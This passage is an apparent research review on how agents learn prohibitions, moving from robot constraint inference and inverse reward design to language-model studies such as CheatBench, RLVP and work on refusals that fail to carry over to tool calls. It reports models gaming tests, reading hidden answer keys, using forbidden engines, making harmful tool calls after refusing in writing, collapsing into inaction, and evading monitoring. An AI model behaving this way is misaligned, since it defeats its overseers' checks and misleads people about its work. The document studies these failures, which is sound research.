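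One experiment divided a floor into squares one foot wide and used recordings of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on it. Recordings of people crossing the floor without the obstacle provided the task reward. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle. It missed some of the squares the obstacle covered, but the squares it marked made routes through the missed ones unlikely. It also marked three squares that should have been free.

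The method could forbid only squares, because Scobee and Sastry gave it no other features. That was adequate for a fixed obstacle. But if the volunteers had been walking round a person who stood still, the method would presumably have marked the same squares, and those squares would have stayed forbidden after the person left.

Adding a feature for people doesn't necessarily help. Suppose somebody stands on the left bridge in every demonstration, and every demonstrator takes the right one. "Stay off the left bridge" and "stay off an occupied bridge" then rule out the same paths, so Z(C) and the likelihood are the same for both. Even a thousand more demonstrations like these wouldn't distinguish the two rules, but one demonstrator crossing the left bridge when it was empty would, because "stay off the left bridge" forbids that path. Demonstrators who wait for the person to leave and then cross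 also provide this evidence.

Demonstrations can't reveal a prohibition that nobody had a reason to break. On a simulated grid, Scobee and Sastry's method failed to find a ban on one diagonal move because agents would hardly ever have used that move anyway. The method also requires that no demonstration violates the constraint, so one careless demonstrator who broke the wider rule would make the method reject it.

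The formula holds exactly only if actions have predictable results, and results are hard to predict around pedestrians. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extend the method to environments with chance events and estimate how much risk the demonstrators tolerate. *ILCL* (2025) infers constraints in temporal logic, which can depend on the order of events. It tests them by training new policies under the inferred constraints in randomly generated environments and counting the episodes that violate the true constraint. This kind of test could show whether a method had learned a constraint about the person or the place, as long as the person's position changed in the new environments.

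*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a similar ambiguity in rewards. Demonstrations in one environment generally leave part of the reward undetermined, but earlier research had found that two environments can be enough if actions have sufficiently different effects in them. Separate experiments had shown that deliberately chosen environments yield more transferable rewards than random ones. The paper adds algorithms for choosing the environments, with guarantees about how much data the algorithms need.

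### Avoiding a collision or keeping a distance

Demonstrators may also avoid more than they object to. A driver who never hits a tree also never gets into a position where hitting one is unavoidable. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best way to drive is the same whether the driver aims to avoid only the tree or these positions as well. Safe demonstrations therefore can't show which aim the driver has, and the method the paper studies infers a constraint that also rules out these positions.

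How much larger the forbidden region is depends on the vehicle. Qadri and colleagues gave the method about 200 demonstrations of a simulated vehicle driving round an obstacle, and it inferred a larger region for a sluggish vehicle than for an agile one. An agile vehicle that used the constraint inferred for the sluggish one would avoid positions it could easily escape.

If people steer a heavy delivery robot and always stay two tiles behind pedestrians, we can't tell whether they are being considerate or just need the room to brake. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from vehicles that move differently, inferring a constraint for each, and keeping only what all the constraints forbid. This would remove a margin that only the heavy robot needs. If people kept the same distance with a robot that could stop instantly, the margin would remain, which would be evidence that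 people object to crowding itself. Demonstrations can therefore distinguish the wider rule from cautious driving only if they come from more than one kind of robot.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that a designer's written reward works well in the environments the designer had in mind, but may be wrong elsewhere. The designer supplies the written reward R_enc, a model of the training environment and a set of rewards that could be the intended one. For each candidate R_int, the method computes

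P(R_int | R_enc) ∝ P(R_int) · e^(βV) / Z(R_int)

V is the value, under R_int, of what an agent optimising R_enc would do in the training environment. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and Z(R_int) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written.

They tested this with a simulated robot that had to reach a target quickly and stay off grass. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps also had lava, which the designer had forgotten about, on 5 percent of their cells. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same route on the training map, so the written reward is not evidence for one over the other. The robot drew several candidate rewards from the computed distribution and chose the route with the best worst-case result across them. It entered lava less often than a robot that took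 the written reward literally.

In a harder version, the robot had no sensor for lava and received only 50 noisy measurements of each cell. The method still helped, but both robots did worse when they first had to classify every cell as dirt, grass or target, because they could mistake lava for the target. No human designers took part, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list studies with people as future work.

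Whether this method would keep a robot off an occupied bridge depends on whether people used the bridge in training. Suppose two candidates for the intended reward start out equally likely. The first penalises only pushes, and the second also subtracts 0.5 for following someone onto the bridge. If the bridge was always empty in training, the written penalty for pushing fits both equally well. When the robot later meets someone on the bridge, following is worth 0.349 under the first candidate and −0.151 under the second, while waiting is worth 0.229 under both, so a robot that plans for the worst case waits.

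Now suppose people did cross the bridge in training and the robot followed them. Let β be 10, and suppose the designer could have written only two rewards, one leading to following and the other to waiting. A designer who objected only to pushes would have written the reward that leads to following with a probability of 0.77, and one who also objected to following would have written it with a probability of 0.02. Given that reward, the chance that the designer objected to following falls from 50 percent to about 3 percent. A robot that maximised its expected return would then follow people, and one that planned for the worst case would wait only if the wider reward was among the candidates it had drawn.

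Inverse reward design is therefore useful for situations the designer never considered, but it can entrench an omission in situations that were part of training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* makes the related objection that the method assumes the written reward leads to nearly optimal behaviour, which doesn't hold in any of the paper's four test problems.

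*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) builds on the method by letting the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments, then treating them all as evidence about a single intended reward. The designer could write one reward for an empty bridge and another for a busy one, which might draw attention to the question of following people. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces how much an agent learns from a reward that is likely to be wrong. This approach is similarly cautious, but it requires some sign that the reward is unreliable, and a missing penalty may not provide one.

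Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that because their robot plans for the worst case, it avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. They expect that asking the designer about uncertain cases will work better than always avoiding them. On the bridge, the robot could ask whether it may follow people, and the answer would be the comparison that a reward model needs.

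### Expected conduct and more effective conduct

Dargasz sees a trade-off between human feedback, which ties the agent to conduct that people readily accept, and a formula, which may allow better strategies. She doesn't test this trade-off, but her simulations contain some examples of it.

The agent that learned where a person would fall in and waited there beforehand is a good surprise. Few judges would have thought to ask for this, but most would probably approve once they saw the rescue. An agent that follows people across the bridge also surprises its judge and delivers four steps sooner, but the person it follows gets nothing in return. The formula G ¬push allows both strategies because it doesn't depend on who benefits.

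An agent trained on human comparisons can learn behaviour its judges couldn't have imagined, because they only have to recognise good behaviour when they see it. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of feedback, and on some tasks human feedback led to better performance than the real reward. However, the judges need to see enough of what happens. In a two-second clip, a robot that turns away from its delivery to stand on the bank looks as if it has made a mistake, but a recording of the whole episode would also show the rescue.

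The case for doing what people expect seems strongest for prohibitions. People sharing a narrow bridge with a robot have to guess what it will do next, and a surprising move can frighten them even if it is safe. If the rule is meant partly to spare them this, then the robot's conduct is right partly because they accept it. But someone who is drowning is better off with the faster rescue, even if no one expected it. It therefore seems reasonable to give the judges more say over what the robot may not do than over how it carries out a rescue.

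Judges can be wrong about prohibitions too. Dargasz's judge expects a robot that is already on the bridge to stop when someone else steps on, which could leave it blocking the way. She suggests that bad outcomes should prompt judges to reconsider their reasoning, so recordings of a blocked bridge might change what they expect of the robot.

She also leaves open who is entitled to judge. A customer waiting for a parcel and a pedestrian on the bridge might answer the same comparison differently. If 45 percent of the answers come from pedestrians who always prefer waiting, and 55 percent from customers who always prefer following, the best-fitting x is ln(0.45/0.55), or about −0.2. The reward model would then give the robot a small bonus for stepping onto an occupied bridge.

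## Narrowly learned rules in language models

Developers also use reward to teach large language models what they may not do. A model might lose reward for explaining how to forge a prescription and so learn to refuse. To show that it had learned too narrow a rule, we would need to know what the developers wanted to prevent and what the training penalised. We would also need a case where the model avoids the penalised behaviour but still does what the developers wanted to prevent. Few studies of language models provide all three. Most show a model gaming a task, or breaking a rule given in its instructions rather than learned in training.

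### Reasoning models that game their tasks

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues put language models in eight situations where an unintended action scores well. In one, the model is a customer service agent who must give each customer a link for rating the conversation. It games the task if it leaves out the link more often with angry customers than with friendly ones. In another, the model can reach its sales quota only by logging invalid sales. In two coding settings, one of the tests expects a wrong answer, so only an incorrect program can pass every test.

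Every frontier model tested gamed its task at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

To find out whether reinforcement learning contributes to this, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models before and after training meant to improve reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in all four, by between 32 and 170 percent of its original value. The smallest rise was in a model that, before this training, had already learned from the written reasoning of other trained models. The next smallest was 56 percent. The increase averaged 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others, perhaps because much of the training was on coding problems.

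Some of the increase may reflect greater ability. Before the training, the models had more trouble with complicated settings, and a model that can't make progress on a task can't game it. Letting models reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models in that comparison gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them.

Changing the prompt to let the model give up on an impossible task sharply reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models, but made no difference or slightly increased it for the rest. Forbidding the particular exploit, for instance by telling the model not to hard-code answers to the tests, reduced gaming by every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already rarely gamed. With this instruction, gaming nearly disappeared in the sales setting but fell only slightly in the coding ones. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect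 such instructions to work less well in practice, because nobody will know all the exploits to forbid.

A model could obey the ban on hard-coding and still game the test by writing a general-looking method that happens to produce the wrong answer. That would be a narrow reading of the prohibition, but the prohibition is in the model's prompt, and nobody trained the model to follow that particular rule. The study is good evidence that training on reward can make gaming more common, but it doesn't test how models learn prohibitions.

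### CheatBench

*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer agents in ten categories of task, including mathematical research, creative writing, board games and software engineering. In nearly every task, the agent is expected to work honestly but has an opportunity to cheat. In one, the agent competes to work out a photograph's location from what is visible in the picture. The image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. Noticing the metadata doesn't count as cheating, but trying to read the file does.

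The overall score averages the ten categories. It ranged from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7. (One category, sycophancy, measures how far an agent shifts its estimates towards the user's views, so the average isn't strictly a share of episodes.)

Most prompts don't say what is forbidden. Phan and colleagues argue that an explicit ban would turn the task into a test of following instructions and could lead the agent to suspect that someone was checking. They did try adding a short reminder to the prompts for four of the agents. The table gives the overall scores, rounded to whole percentages.

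| Agent | No reminder | "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work." | "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |

The instruction "Don't cheat!" doesn't explain what cheating is, so if it nearly eliminates cheating in GPT-6 Astra, the model must already have been able to recognise most of the forbidden acts as cheating. It therefore cheated because it often didn't act on its idea of cheating unless reminded, not because that idea was too narrow. Gemini 3.8 Flash might have a narrower idea of cheating, or it might disregard the reminder.

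In an even clearer case, Claude Opus 5 was designing a protein for a work assessment and wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy a colleague's submission. In its next command, it read the beginning of the colleague's file.

The tasks closest to our question are two timed interviews, one about factoring a number and the other about finding numbers that add up to a target. The rule again comes from the prompt, which forbids computing with code but doesn't mention the answer key that the agent can find on the computer. An agent that reads the key without computing follows the wording of the ban but defeats its purpose. Six of the nine agents cheated in every one of these interviews, but the published rate counts forbidden computation and reading the key together, so it doesn't show how many agents used this loophole.

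The scores also depend heavily on the setup. When Phan and colleagues replaced the software that connects Muse Spark 1.3 to its tools, the model's average score over nine categories rose from 41.6 to 96.6 percent. They also changed one sentence in another researcher's chess test, so that it no longer asked the agent to beat the best chess programs. GPT-6 Astra then consulted a forbidden chess engine in 15 percent of games, down from 90 percent.

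Phan and colleagues cite real incidents as a reason for CheatBench, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems and reward gaming was a contributing factor. They also mention agents that have tried to evade monitoring. Reward gaming can contribute to an incident even when the agents haven't learned a prohibition too narrowly, and CheatBench doesn't test whether narrowly learned prohibitions explain such incidents.

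### Obeying by doing nothing

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language models with penalties. The model makes several attempts at each task, and training makes it more likely to repeat the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group.

Li and Shi trained a model with 30 billion parameters to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks each step. The model lost reward for every step that Lean rejected, but gained nothing for making progress or finishing. In all three training runs, each with a different random seed, its success rate fell to about zero. Li and Shi's explanation is that the model learned to avoid errors by not attempting the proofs. This is an interpretation, since they report how often the model succeeded but not how often it tried, but it is plausible because a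 model that attempts no steps loses no reward.

Suppose that the model attempts n steps, that Lean rejects a share f of them, and that each rejection costs w. The expected return is

−w · f · n

This can never be more than zero, and it is zero if the model attempts nothing. A proof without errors also scores zero, so the penalty doesn't favour it over doing nothing. Following people and waiting on the bridge are tied in the same way. But the model has to learn to write a flawless proof, whereas it can do nothing without learning anything. Doing nothing is the easiest way to obey almost any prohibition, because a prohibition only rules out certain acts, and an agent that does nothing performs none of them.

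A reward for finishing changes this, though not immediately. If a finished proof earns 1 and the model finishes with probability q, an attempt is worth

q − w · f · n

With ten steps and a penalty of 0.1 for each of four rejections, the model has to succeed more than 40 percent of the time before trying is better than giving up. Early in training it may rarely succeed. If all its attempts fail, they differ only in their penalties, so the penalties alone determine what it learns. It may then learn to give up before it has learned to write proofs.

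With a credit for progress added to the penalty, the model still collapsed in two of three runs, but reached perfect success in the third. With each of three signals that contained no penalty, it kept proving theorems in every run. Li and Shi describe a similar collapse in simulated airline customer service, where one rule was to confirm before making certain calls, and the easiest way never to break it was to stop making those calls.

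A model that stops writing proofs has learned too broad a rule and given up far more than its designers wanted. By contrast, the rule learned by a robot that avoids pushing people but still crowds them is too narrow. Both behaviours are nevertheless among the best available under the rewards the agents were given.

To remedy this, Li and Shi add the penalty to the reward for success, give credit for the permitted alternative, and start training with a few demonstrations. They tested this on simulated system administration and customer service, with rules such as reading a file before changing it. Models trained only on success broke the rules in nearly every episode, while models trained with the full method broke them in almost none and still did their tasks. In a more realistic test with a real command line, a penalty on destructive commands reduced violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode.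 Success was low either way, at about 10 percent with the penalty and 12 percent without it, but the model trained with the penalty stayed active. It took about 13 productive actions per episode, compared with about 4 for the model trained without it.

This is the closest parallel to the robot's penalty for pushing, because a language model learned a prohibition from a penalty and then mostly obeyed it. But the same rules seem to both assign the penalty and count the violations. If so, a model that learned to destroy data with a command the rules don't list would be recorded as having no violations, like Dargasz's robot when it follows people.

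A model acting as judge might recognise destructive commands that nobody had listed. Li and Shi tried something like this in a small consumer-service task, with a copy of the trained model as its own judge. The judge caught every violation that the written rules caught, but it also flagged about 6 percent of harmless actions. Violations stayed at 0.94 per episode, compared with 0.38 under the written rules, and the model never succeeded at its task. Li and Shi call the written rules decisive in every run. However, average success under those rules was 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would give. (Li works for Pine AI, a company whose assistant makes phone calls for its users.)

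### From written refusals to tool calls

A language model connected to tools can also act, for example by opening a patient's record or transferring money. Developers have mostly taught and tested refusals in written answers. A model might therefore learn to refuse certain requests in writing but still carry them out when it has the tools. This would resemble the result on the swapped bridges, where the agent had learned to avoid pushing people only in the place where it trained.

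Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six frontier models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including medicine, finance and law. They looked for runs in which the model made a forbidden call and then refused the request in its final message. Even when the prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised, this happened 219 times, in roughly 5 percent of the runs with harmful requests. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in writing 266 times and made a forbidden call in 211 of those runs (79 percent). Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a forbidden call in 7 percent of the runs in which it refused.

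Some of these refusals may not contradict what the model did. Cartagena and Teixeira score the message that comes after all the tool calls, so a model may have opened a record, seen that it was confidential and then declined to pass it on. It would still have broken a rule against opening the record, but it wouldn't have done something it had already refused to do. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that the order of events doesn't always show what the model was trying to do.

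Much of the good behaviour also comes from inaction. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80 percent of runs, compared with 21 to 33 percent for the other models, but it used no tools in 74 percent of its runs. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 percent of the time.

Cartagena and Teixeira also tested a program that blocks forbidden calls, much like a shield added after training. The program reduced the share of runs in which private data appeared in the model's answers by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, although a drop of less than about 10 points could have gone undetected.

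A more direct comparison gives a model the same harmful request with and without tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, did this with five open models and 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. They took the requests that a model refused in chat and calculated

share not carried over = (refused in chat and unsafe with tools) / (refused in chat)

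This measure doesn't penalise a model for requests it would have accepted anyway. The table's last column is for prompts that put more pressure on the model.

| Model | Refused in chat | Of these, unsafe with tools | Of these, unsafe under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
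| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen3-14B was more than twice as likely as Llama-3.1-70B to do with tools what it had refused to do in chat. A model's written refusals therefore don't reliably predict its actions.

The chat prompts don't mention tools, while the other prompts ask the model to use them, so the wording may explain part of the difference in results. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the failures to the tools alone.

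They also looked inside the models for a pattern of activity associated with refusing. In four of the five, this pattern was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to the strength it had in chat prevented between 13 and 90 percent of the unsafe calls, mostly because the models made no call. At least 80 percent of the calls they still made were unsafe. The pattern seems to have more effect on whether a model acts than on which action it chooses.

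### Whether the training covered tool calls

These studies come closer than the gaming benchmarks to showing a prohibition learned too narrowly, since the models refuse in writing and then do the harmful thing by other means. But neither study had access to the reward that taught the models to refuse. If that reward depended only on the written answer, it did not penalise harmful tool calls, which is a specification gap. If it would have penalised the call, the model learned a narrower rule than the reward encoded, which is closer to goal misgeneralisation. We could distinguish the two cases by applying the training reward to the recorded episodes, as we did for the swapped bridges, but for most models only the developer could do this.

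*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) favours the first explanation, arguing that alignment objectives for text don't directly govern how a model selects tools. That may be right for models trained mainly on conversations, but some developers may also have penalised harmful tool calls, and outsiders can't easily find out whether they did.

The models can apply the prohibition to tool calls at least partly when reminded. When the prompt contained a safety reminder instead of a neutral description, the share of refusals that didn't carry over to tool calls fell from 25 to 3 percent in Gemma 3 27B and from 63 to 39 percent in Qwen3-14B. As with the reminders in CheatBench, Gemma's large drop suggests that it could recognise most of the harmful calls but often didn't apply the rule without a reminder.

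*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a small experiment on language models with a tool that retrieves information. Across seven models, the measured rate of refusing in writing while still calling the tool was 33.6 percent. The researchers then trained models to refuse in writing and checked whether they also stopped calling the tool. In three combinations of model and training method, there was evidence that the refusal carried over to tool calls without making the model worse at the harmless requests in the test. The same method didn't work cleanly on every model.

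With only one training run per model, chance could explain some of these differences. Still, the result counts against assuming that a prohibition learned in writing never carries over to tool use, and against relying on it to do so. *Before Retrieval Begins* proposes comparing models trained on written refusals alone, on tool decisions alone, and on both, with the same amount of training. If harmful calls stopped only in the models trained on tool decisions, developers would have to penalise the calls themselves.
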